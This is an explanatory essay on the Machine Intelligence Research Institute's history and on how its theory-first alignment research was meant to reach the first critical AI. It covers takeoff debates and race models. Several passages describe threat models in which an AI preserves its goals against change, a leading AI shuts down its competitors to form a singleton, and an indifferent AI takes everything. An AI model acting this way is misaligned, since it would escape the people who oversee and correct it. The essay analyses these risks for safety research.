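# How theory-first alignment research expected to reach the project that builds the first critical AI

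## What was the theory, and who was supposed to use it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI systems more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in January 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea of the "Singularity" to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion.

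The organisation is best known for theory-first alignment research, which tries to understand mathematically how a safe advanced AI would reason and hold goals before anyone builds one. Critics have mostly asked whether this was the right mathematics. A separate question is how the results were supposed to make it into the first critical AI.

### What Friendly AI meant

The Institute called its goal Friendly AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introduction for general readers, defined it as an AI whose actions are "on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity". In the design document *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applied the term to any system at least advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. "Friendly" described the system's outward behaviour, and the system did not need to contain a copy of human friendliness. By 2010 the emphasis had shifted from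 behaviour to motivations, and Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of "benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement".

Stability mattered because the Institute expected the first very powerful AI to grow out of a seed AI. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a 2001 notice that Yudkowsky supplied, defines this as "AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would write the first version, and the system would then write its own successors. The goals the programmers gave it would have to survive a long series of rewrites that no human carried out and perhaps no human could follow.

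An AI's goals could survive changes to its own code because the AI would judge each change by the goals it already has. It would predict what it would do after the change, and a change that made it better at pursuing its current goals would look attractive. A change that left it wanting something else would look bad, because the altered AI would stop working for what the present one wants. Yudkowsky and colleagues compare this to offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people to die. On this argument, an AI would preserve most goals, and a designer would not need to add a conscience module that restrains the AI against its own preferences.

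The same reasoning applies to bad goals. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, the stock example in this literature, has as much reason to refuse to become benevolent as Gandhi has to refuse to become a murderer. The designer therefore has to choose the right mind early, from an enormous space of possible ones.

The argument also assumes that the AI correctly foresees the results of its own changes, which is hard to guarantee over many changes. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine a million successive code changes, none of which can be allowed to be catastrophic. If each change has an independent probability *p* of corrupting the goals, the chance that they survive *n* changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an error rate of one in a million, the goals survive a million changes only about 37 per cent of the time. Raising that to 99.9 per cent takes an error rate of one in a billion, which testing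 alone could hardly establish, since it would take billions of trials without a failure, under conditions that match the real ones. In an October 2013 strategy discussion with outside critics, transcribed in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said he wanted a way of self-modifying that does not add an independent risk of error at every step, because something like a proof is at its core.

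Because nobody can predict the world the AI will act in, the proof was meant to cover what the AI tries to do, not whether it succeeds. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrate this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting its program could not show that it would beat him, but might well show that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. Computer chips are almost perfectly predictable, so a strong guarantee about an AI's motives seemed possible even where one about outcomes was not.

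Researchers also had to decide which goals an AI should preserve. A fixed list would not work. The 2010 paper points out that an AI that faithfully kept the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper tentatively suggested holding constant a more indirect instruction, such as doing what we would have asked for if we had known everything the AI knows. Yudkowsky had already divided the work along similar lines in 2001. He called getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly the problem of content, getting it to learn such things the problem of acquisition, and getting it to *want* to learn them the problem of structure. He thought only structure was peculiar to Friendly AI, because anyone building a capable AI would have to solve problems like the other two anyway.

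This was more a research programme than a theory. In a 2014 profile of itself, MIRI listed several problems as still open: how an AI could preserve its original goals while learning and changing its code, how to give it desirable goals in the first place, and how to make advanced AIs cooperate with one another and with modified versions of themselves. It estimated that perhaps fewer than five people worldwide worked on Friendly AI full time, and warned that mathematical problems of this sort often take several decades to solve. Anyone who meant to use the theory would therefore have had to wait for it or help finish it.

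### The delivery problem

According to the profile, the good that MIRI hoped to do for future generations would have to reach them largely "via the technical design of the first self-improving smarter-than-human AIs". The critical AI is the first AI capable enough that its behaviour largely decides what happens next, and the critical project is the group that builds it. Adoption means that the critical project designs its system according to the theory. The theory protects nobody if the critical project does not use it, even if every other laboratory does. How much this one group matters depends on whether a single project can pull far ahead of everyone else, an event known as a local takeoff.

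A project could know about a theory without adopting it. In 2001, Yudkowsky listed separately the intelligence required to invent a workable theory of Friendliness, to apply it, and to accept that Friendliness is necessary at all. The Institute could hope to invent the theory, but people in the critical project, whom it might never have met, would have to accept and apply it. Yudkowsky drew an analogy to programming, where good programmers write modular code, with cleanly separated parts, but a law requiring it would only make programmers who had missed the idea write code that looked modular. He was criticizing legislation, but the point seems to hold for any outside pressure, since a project could copy the visible features of a Friendly design and miss the substance.

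Yudkowsky also thought the problem might get worse with time. As computing power grew, building an AI would take less talent, but making it Friendly would take as much as before. If money then mattered more than brilliance, he wrote, humanity's safety would depend on how many AI researchers knew of a workable theory and accepted it.

The October 2013 discussion dealt directly with how the theory would reach the people building AI. Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called the meeting. A year earlier he had published his reasons for not recommending MIRI to donors, and he told the others that he kept having conversations about MIRI's bad strategy without really knowing what MIRI was doing or why. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc there and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic,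 joined him. Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, represented MIRI. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript before publishing it (MIRI 2014), so it is better evidence of the participants' positions than of their exact words.

Karnofsky asked, among other things, whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI, perhaps with another organisation, or about producing "public goods", meaning results that anyone could use.

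### Four routes

Between them, the Institute's documents and its critics suggest four ways in which the theory could have come to shape the critical AI.

The theorists could build the first critical AI themselves. They would then not need to persuade another project to use the theory, because the people who understood it would be writing the code. But a small nonprofit would have to build it before every company, university and government, including those that spend nothing on safety.

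The theorists could instead equip a like-minded project. Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that the work did not necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but that the project would need a level of concern "way, way beyond" anything he saw in existing AI projects, and would have to have worked with that concern from the ground up. The theorists would then not have to race to build the AI themselves, provided that such a project exists, is ahead, and listens to them.

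A looser plan is to publish, argue and make friends, so that whoever ends up leading has already absorbed the theory. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess the leader's identity in advance. The Institute was doing some of this almost from the start, and according to a 2001 notice on the Foresight Institute site, it was beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other AI projects. Yudkowsky was optimistic at the time because he thought the most advanced projects would tend to attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Yudkowsky and colleagues later called the Institute too small to do all the necessary research and said that it aimed to seed programmes elsewhere. The plan's main weakness is that a leader can read the theory without acting on it. By 2013 Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching a random project on the verge of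 disaster with a set of results that would make its AI safe.

The remaining possibility is to stop everyone from building AI until the theory is ready. This would allow more time, but it would not settle who eventually builds the critical AI, and that builder would still have to adopt the theory. For many years the Institute thought such a halt was hopeless. When Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in 2000 that humanity give up certain technologies, Yudkowsky replied that Joy's "we" assumed a unity humanity did not have. He argued that computing power would keep getting cheaper, bringing AI within reach of uncooperative states, then factions, then a lone hacker. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide halt should first try it on nuclear weapons. The 2010 paper was milder, but it too predicted that the benefits and competitive advantages of AI would make a restrictive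 treaty hard to enforce. The idea came up again in 2013 only as a hypothetical, when Muehlhauser remarked that other approaches would open up "if we get to convince the whole world to stop building AI".

### Which route, and when

An organisation can follow several of these routes at once, and the Institute generally did, but the one it emphasised changed. The main evidence up to 2013 is the statement of purpose in its tax filings, which Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reproduces.

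| Period | Route in front | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Build it | The filings give the purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007–2009 | Build it, with a research community alongside | The filings add support for other people's research; annual Singularity Summits; the discussion site LessWrong |
| 2010–2012 | Publish and influence | The filings now speak of developing "the theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI |
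| 2013–2016 | Publish and influence, with building in reserve | A turn from public outreach to mathematics in April 2013; the filings mention implementing such an AI only "as necessary" |
| 2017–2022 | Private research, of use only to MIRI itself or to a project it trusts | A new, engineering-heavy research push; from 2018, results stay internal by default; in December 2020 MIRI's leadership says that the push has largely failed |
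| From 2023 | Stop everyone | MIRI puts policy and communications ahead of research and seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI |

The first row does not show that the Institute's founders originally wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Timelines reports that Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

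Official purposes also only roughly reflect what people inside the organisation believed. In October 2013, six months after the turn to mathematics, Yudkowsky described the mission to Karnofsky as "just go do it", because civilisation was not handling the problem, and he said the community MIRI was gathering was there to do research more than to influence anybody else. Muehlhauser justified the same workshops differently. He agreed that no one else would make the technical progress, but he also expected technical work to attract very able people, get more traction with academics than strategy papers did, and yield strategic insights that nobody would reach by armchair reasoning. Yudkowsky's case left much less room for influence, because he thought a self-improving AI might go from unremarkable to overwhelming before the world outside the project had learned anything from it.

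## Why did a local takeoff make one project's choices decisive?

The argument that one project's choices would settle the outcome has four steps:

1. An AI that improves its own design uses the improved version to look for the next improvement, so its gains compound.
2. The gains stay mostly inside the project that made them, so that project pulls away from its rivals.
3. At some point the lead is so large that no rival can catch up or undo what the leading AI does.
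4. From then on the future depends on what that AI is trying to do, and so on how one project designed it.

### How a week's lead could become permanent

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates compounding with a nuclear pile. The average number of neutrons that each neutron produces is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a few of the neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same *k*, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, the corresponding questions are how much each round of self-improvement adds to its ability to improve itself, and how long a round takes. Yudkowsky adds that he does not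 mean this as an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent.

A lead grows when improvements compound and rivals cannot copy them, so compounding alone does not produce a single winner. The world economy compounds, but the leading country has not left the others behind, because knowledge crosses borders. In Yudkowsky's example, China was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by 3, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out. Early humans did leave chimpanzees behind, and their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

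In the most local scenario that Yudkowsky describes, the leader is only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor. If two projects follow the same exponential path, with capability doubling every *d* days, a project that is *L* days ahead has 2^(*L*/*d*) times the capability of the other. A seven-day lead is therefore an advantage of about 1 per cent if capability doubles every year, but a factor of 128 if it doubles every day. Yudkowsky expected growth to be faster than exponential, so this ratio would also grow during the takeoff.

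The leading AI could then shut its competitors down or limit their growth. The result would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world with a single decision-maker at the highest level. Whether the AI would do this depends on its goals. Yudkowsky thought an AI indifferent to people would take everything, and he illustrated this with made-up payoffs of 1,000 for taking everything and 10 for sharing its technology and trading. A Friendly AI might have the same power and harm nobody.

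In a 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn stated the third step, calling all fast takeoffs dangerous because they are "one-way transitions that we can't course-correct nor reverse" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Karnofsky questioned the fourth step. He described a powerful AI that only answers questions, the way Google Maps gives directions without driving the car. He said such a system could appear overnight and make its owner enormously powerful, but what happened next would depend on the owner's intentions, and research on Friendliness would probably make little difference. Tallinn agreed that the research would not help much by then, but he thought a self-improving AI was more likely, and that the research could still make it more probable that a Friendly AI came first. The fourth step therefore requires the winning AI to pursue its own goals as well as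 be powerful.

If takeoff is local, Yudkowsky said, "we mainly want the lead project at any given point" to be putting enough effort into Friendly AI. He also thought that "enough" was a threshold, so a project that did slightly better than its rivals would gain nothing if it still fell short. Dialling nine tenths of his phone number correctly does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to him, and an AI with most of human values might likewise produce a future with almost nothing of value.

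### The debate with Robin Hanson

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, mainly disputed the second step. In late 2008, he and Yudkowsky argued about it in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to build better tools, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart, whose team introduced the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968, had come closest to this. Engelbart understood long before most people that computer tools could be used to improve one another, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community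 of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not made his engineers much faster at building tools, whereas an AI that rewrites itself would run on its own improvements.

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed on which factors decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, but disagreed about how AI would score on them. On Hanson's list, for instance, a design that depends on a few crucial choices widens the gap, while information leaks and shared standards narrow it. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry spread much more evenly, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs.

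Yudkowsky argued for a local takeoff mostly on the grounds that AI systems could not easily share knowledge or improvements. AI programs of the day did not exchange what they had learned, and nobody could buy ready-made concepts and plug them into a new system. If two AIs each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it, they in effect think in different languages, even if they run the same code. Sharing is harder still between AIs with different designs, and this applies to improvements in source code as much as to knowledge. An AI clever enough to adapt another system's improvements to itself would already understand AI theory, and by that point, he argued, takeoff should already have begun somewhere.

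Hanson thought the incompatibility between AI systems was temporary. New technologies first appear in many forms and then settle on a few standards, after which competitors make small variations on the common design. In his view, AI researchers had incompatible systems because they were more interested in writing papers than in making real systems, while commercial developers try much harder to be compatible. He also thought it was fantasy to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. An AI would need a lot of accumulated content, and groups that share content usually beat loners who start from scratch.

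Five years later Yudkowsky said that Hanson's argument and the example of open-source chess programs, which had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, had moved him "significantly" towards thinking a distributed takeoff possible. He still expected a local one, because he thought very large returns on self-improvement would outweigh everything else. If some simple trick produced superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, it would hardly matter how openly the field worked, since the runner-up would not find the trick in those same five seconds. He did not think a trick that extreme was plausible, but the example shows the reasoning behind his view, which is that sharing cannot prevent one project from winning if takeoff is shorter than the time it takes to share.

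Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about whether talk of a single winner could bring one about. Hanson warned that if projects believe one of them will take everything, they will race, hide their results and refuse to cooperate, and so create the situation they feared. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing three kinds of technology. In the first, the landscape is smooth, and nobody dominates even if nobody shares. In the second, it is steep, and one participant will dominate unless the participants share. He put molecular nanotechnology in this second group and agreed that beliefs about a single winner could be self-fulfilling there. But he thought AI belonged to a third kind, where the landscape has cliffs. Even if participants shared everything up to some date, the next discovery could still leave one of them able to take over the world.

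On a steep landscape without cliffs, an agreement to share would achieve much of what the Institute hoped to achieve by persuading the leader, but with cliffs it would only postpone the question of what the leader had built. Hanson did not deny that cliffs were possible, but said that to claim AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology "you need a damn good additional argument", and that he had not seen one.

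### Five projects

Suppose takeoff is local and five projects have a 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent chance of being first. The probability that the critical AI follows the theory is then the sum of the chances of the projects that adopt it. If only the favourite adopts it, the probability is 40 per cent. If only the other four adopt it, the probability is 60 per cent, even though they make up four fifths of the field. Persuading a project therefore raises the probability by that project's chance of being first, so persuading the favourite adds more than persuading the last three together.

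The theorists should sometimes approach the runner-up instead of the favourite. Suppose the favourite has a 40 per cent chance of winning and the runner-up has a 25 per cent chance. If the theorists have a one in ten chance of persuading the favourite and a one in four chance of persuading the runner-up, approaching the favourite adds an average of 4 percentage points to the chance that the winning project is persuaded, while approaching the runner-up adds 6.25. Even if they persuade the favourite, there is a 60 per cent chance that another project wins, and in a local takeoff persuading only a losing project doesn't help.

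The sums also assume that adopting the theory doesn't change a project's chances of building the first critical AI. This is unlikely, because building safely takes extra time and resources. Suppose the favourite is on course to finish six months before the runner-up, but building safely would add twelve months. If the favourite adopts the theory and the runner-up ignores it, the runner-up finishes six months ahead and builds the first critical AI without the theory, even though the Institute persuaded the favourite.

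A project can adopt the theory and still finish first only if its lead over the fastest project that does not adopt is longer than the delay adoption causes. Suppose that the third project is fourteen months behind the favourite. If the favourite and the runner-up both adopt, both lose twelve months, and the favourite still finishes two months before the third. The runner-up counted for only 25 points in the simple sum, but its adoption allows the favourite to adopt without losing. If the theory delayed a project by only five months, the favourite could adopt alone and still finish first.

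### Racing to the precipice

A project that fully understands the danger may still decide to cut its precautions. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how far competing teams would cut theirs if they all understood it.

The model has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting, because the differences in capability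 between teams are usually larger than what a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* from each extra win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in *n* that it would have won anyway. No team can gain by changing its safety level when these two effects balance, which happens when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, or *s* = µ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

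If every team can see every other team's capability, only the leader and the runner-up matter. The leader has to go just fast enough that the runner-up does not find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. The leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes hardly any precautions, which is a more general form of the six-month problem.

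With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually increase the risk, and lower enmity always reduces it. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that took no risks. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest, because a team has no special reason to gamble unless it knows it is weak.

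The race model is simple and assumes that the first AI settles the outcome, so it is not evidence that a takeoff would be local. It does suggest that persuading projects of the danger may not be enough. Hanson had suggested in 2008 that projects would take roughly appropriate care if they all agreed the problem was very serious, and that the main danger was project leaders who wrongly thought they had their creations under control. In the race model, teams can still gamble with safety even though none of them holds a false belief. However, Hanson expected most races to leave the losers in a tolerable position, which corresponds to low enmity in the model. With five teams, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.2, teams that know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals' choose complete safety. The two views are therefore compatible, and the difference between them is how bad it is to lose.

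Both sides of the 2008 debate suggested ways to lower enmity, though neither used the word. Hanson suggested that projects buy shares in one another. Yudkowsky relied on the indirect goal of doing what humanity would want if it knew more, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He argued that projects willing to adopt such a general goal could cooperate more easily than if one wanted to build libertarianism into its AI and another wanted to build in social democracy.

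Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that any team could achieve complete safety by accepting a slower pace. Yudkowsky thought nobody could do that yet, because the necessary mathematics did not exist. Without it, he told Hanson, "all good guys are helpless". If he was right, peace between the projects would have given them time to find the theory, but they would still have had to use it.

### When many projects advance together

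Yudkowsky's opposite extreme was a takeoff with a great many projects, whose AIs are similar enough to trade code, knowledge and improvements freely. Innovators earn more by selling a discovery than by keeping it to themselves, and projects that are behind grow faster than the leaders because they can buy what the leaders have found. By the time anyone learns how to solve 90 per cent of a problem, someone else has solved 88 per cent of it.

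Adoption works differently in such a world. Suppose the percentages in the five-project example are shares of the world's AI activity instead of chances of winning, and only the smallest project, with 8 per cent, uses the theory. An unsafe system elsewhere fails badly, everyone sees it, and projects accounting for half of the remaining activity switch. The share that follows the theory rises to 54 per cent. If half of the remaining activity switches after each later failure, the share reaches 77 per cent after the second and about 88 per cent after the third. It hardly matters which project started, and the favourite's early refusal does little harm. The outcome depends on whether people can see the failures and survive them, and whether good practice spreads faster than the failures grow. The present situation, with several companies at the frontier, is closer to this than to a race with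 one winner.

Yudkowsky agreed that in a distributed takeoff, making only some AIs Friendly would still bring "incremental improvements." One Friendly AI among a million cooperating ones might mean that a millionth of the universe went to things humans value, which is a lot of matter and energy. But he did not think a distributed takeoff was safe for people, because AIs could trade improvements with one another that human brains could not install. He compared humans to a country that nobody can invest in. Machines would have no economic reason to include people in their growth unless somebody had built them to care.

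According to Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting, he also said that he would be "much more optimistic" about civilisation coping if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters, which people could plot on neat charts, leading up to one involving a superintelligence. He did not expect this, because he thought the problems that follow an AI's rapid self-improvement would not show up beforehand. Steinhardt disagreed, saying that the world changes all the time and that a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became superintelligent. If so, developers would meet smaller versions of the problem while they could still fix it.

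Steinhardt also pointed out that companies already wanted AIs that could infer people's goals, such as a program that watches an expert drive and works out what the driver cares about. Yudkowsky said that if he saw "a gradual commercial pathway to CEV", he would set CEV aside and leave it to industry. But he expected commercial systems to stay well below human levels of abstraction until a sudden jump. His concession also covered only a small part of the work, since he had earlier put getting the AI's source of goals right at about 10 per cent of it. The other 90 per cent was designing the rest of the AI so that this source kept working as the AI improved itself, and he offered no commercial route to that.

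### Whether slow takeoff makes the theory unnecessary

In Karnofsky and Tallinn, Karnofsky held that the Institute's work would be relevant only if takeoff was fast. He expected people working with computers to surpass unaided people at understanding intelligence well before any AI did so alone, and thought the tools they developed along the way could make the Institute's early theory obsolete. Tallinn granted that this might happen, but he still put the chance of a fast takeoff that century at 10% or more and thought the stakes justified working on it.

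In January 2013, in an online discussion of the Institute's plans, a defender of the theory argued that the case for it did not depend on a fast takeoff. Even if takeoff were very slow and people lived for decades alongside AIs they did not understand well, the defender argued, those AIs would not help much with making a Friendly one. People cannot debug a system without knowing accurately what it is supposed to be, and they cannot ask it to solve a problem they cannot state. If AIs with the wrong goals gradually gained influence, they would end up in control without an intelligence explosion. A slow takeoff would therefore make the theory slightly less urgent but just as necessary. Yudkowsky similarly noted later that year that for even one AI among many to be Friendly, somebody still has to solve the technical problem before the whole population of AIs takes off.

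Other participants in the discussion doubted that the early systems would be so useless, since developers could test ideas on them, and AIs not quite as able as people might make decent research assistants. The claim that they would be useless seems to me the weak point in the argument, because researchers normally start without a full statement of their problem, and prototypes often help them reach one. Even if the argument succeeds in defending the value of theory, it doesn't show that one project would be especially important, because with decades to spare the theory could come from any laboratory and reach the others as they learned from one another's mistakes.

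## Why did the Singularity Institute plan to build the AI itself, and could it have won?

Yudkowsky had a plan for building smarter-than-human AI before he thought of AI as the main danger. He put *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000) online on 1 January 2000, almost seven months before he and the Atkinses founded the Institute. It explained how a small group of enthusiasts could bring about the Singularity, which he defined as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

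### Outracing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was more likely than anything else to wipe out the human race, so he wanted a greater-than-human intelligence to exist before a nanotechnological war could kill everybody. He set a target date of 2010 and would have preferred 2005. He didn't think AI was most likely to arrive then, but he guessed that humanity had about that long. The seed AI would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". Leaving that decision to the AI makes sense if greater intelligence brings better morals, which Yudkowsky assumed at the time.

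He thought a mind was too complex for one team to build alone, because any project with realistic funding would spend everything on basic tools and a few simple algorithms. He therefore planned to make the core of the AI, an architecture he called Aicore, open source, so that anyone could read the code, change it and send back improvements, as volunteers did with the Linux operating system. He argued that each brilliant idea would attract more programmers to an open project, whereas a closed project would have to pay to develop it.

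Yudkowsky did not want to rely on volunteers joining for the excitement, so he also planned to create an industry around AI as a dull and useful programming tool. It would start as an intelligent debugger and later become part of the programs themselves. Humans have no part of the brain that evolved for reading code, so he expected even a modest AI with a talent for it to help programmers enormously. Information technology made up about half of American capital spending, and he expected companies that wanted to cut their software costs to adopt the AI, try out new ideas on it and generate improvements that everyone could share.

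Yudkowsky's announcement of the plan listed fourteen technological stages, starting with a version of Flare, a new programming language, and then the first version of Aicore. Later stages included a self-optimising compiler and "Ubiquitous AI", and the last was "Transcendence". The Singularity Institute, then only a proposal, would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. It would pay for the first prototype, give the open-source volunteers legal and web support, and fund the team building the final seed AI, which would run on rented supercomputers.

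Nobody can control who finishes an open project first, but under this plan that hardly mattered because anyone's progress on AI brought the good outcome closer.

### A private team

By April 2001, Yudkowsky had added a note to the plan in which he described much of it as obsolete. He wrote that the Institute no longer intended to develop its AI as open source, that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that a private research team would design a seed AI in three stages.

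He changed his plan because he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. He did not mention any fear that careless people would misuse open code. In January 2000 he had thought a mind was beyond any single project with realistic funding, but within sixteen months he was planning to build one with a small private team. He cited no working program to justify the change, only his own theoretical paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*. He kept the older strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

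The Institute's founding mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, which belongs to this second plan. In the 2001 notice he supplied to the Foresight Institute, Yudkowsky wrote that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first AI to surpass humans.

The Institute also wrote its Guidelines on Friendly AI, a set of recommendations for anyone developing such a system. *Creating Friendly AI*, the design document of June 2001, provided the background. According to Yudkowsky, the recommendations included design features that projects might need in the near future for "forward compatibility", presumably so that Friendliness could still work in an early system's more capable successors. In his chapter on policy, he put a minus sign beside regulation and giving up the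 technology, and a plus sign beside "selective support", which seems to mean helping the projects that took Friendliness seriously.

The advice reached at least one rival. The document opens with praise from Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the AI company Webmind, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years, though his praise doesn't show that he adopted the advice. Goertzel later led OpenCog, an open-source attempt at a general AI, which critics of the Institute used as their example of the kind of system that might beat the Institute's.

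Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that advice to builders was not enough. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) called the Institute's neglect of the political process a fundamental error. On his page *SIAI critique*, he reports that Goertzel suggested much of the disagreement was about how quickly the Singularity would develop. That seems right, because legislators could supervise a slow takeoff but might not have time to act in a local one.

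### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Writing *Creating Friendly AI* did not make Yudkowsky slow down. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, an essay from September 2008, he recalls that by 2001 he had noticed the problem of Friendly AI but did not believe, on a gut level, that he could fail at it. He had thought that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too smart to go wrong. He had also argued, as he later heard other AI developers argue, that a project that delays to work on safety will lose to projects that don't care about it.

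In late 2002 he reviewed the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have been fatal. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed despite the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that good arguments for taking a risk do nothing to prevent the bad outcome, and that even the best project in the world could kill everyone. His new rule was to stop until he knew it was safe to continue.

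The rule made it harder to earn AI researchers' respect. Yudkowsky writes that they respected people who had code, or who were ready to write some as soon as they had money, but had no category for someone who intended to build a general AI and was still working out how.

The Institute now had two commitments that were in tension, both stated in its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). Tyler Emerson, its new executive director, announced that the Institute aimed to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the breadth of human abilities. He also stated a policy of not starting any project that might threaten humanity's existence until someone had proved that the result would be good for all of humanity. He thought the AI's design was nearly complete, but that the theory of Friendliness still needed a great deal of work.

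The Institute's development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. The Institute was looking for donors to match up to $10,000 in contributions towards his subsistence salary, and the gifts it listed for March and April 2004 came to roughly $9,000. Emerson thought the Institute was close enough to begin forming the rest of the team. Ten years later, MIRI still considered how to preserve an AI's goals an unsolved problem.

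### Why the Institute, and why AI

The Singularity Institute was a small organisation, and it chose AI partly because AI was cheap. In December 2002 Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and that he would give his ideas to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year to get started. No such funder had appeared. Emerson's bulletin argued that AI was easier to start on than brain-computer interfaces, and that a small or medium-sized organisation could do more to advance it.

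The other part was that nobody else seemed to be trying to build a Friendly one. Yudkowsky made this argument in a video that was online by 2011, which a participant quoted in the discussion of Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). He said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI for one to exist, so the founders set up an organisation to do it: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." He described his own job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building it.

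This is a good argument for working on the theory, because the Institute was almost alone in doing so, but a much weaker one for building the AI. Many others were trying to build a general AI, and one of them could ruin the plan by finishing first.

### Legg's objection

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would co-found DeepMind two years later, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that a group that solved Friendliness before building a powerful AI was unlikely to be first. He understood this to be the Institute's plan. He expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building the first powerful AI, and he thought anyone working on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things.

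Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI problems are AI problems with many of the possible solutions ruled out because they are unstable, and that no one could write a separate module to make the AI do the right thing. He added that people will not see what the problem requires until they can stop thinking about their rivals and the time pressure.

Legg said that this did not change his point. The Institute was one small group among many around the world, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. So it would probably not be first, in which case its work was "unlikely to affect the future of humanity".

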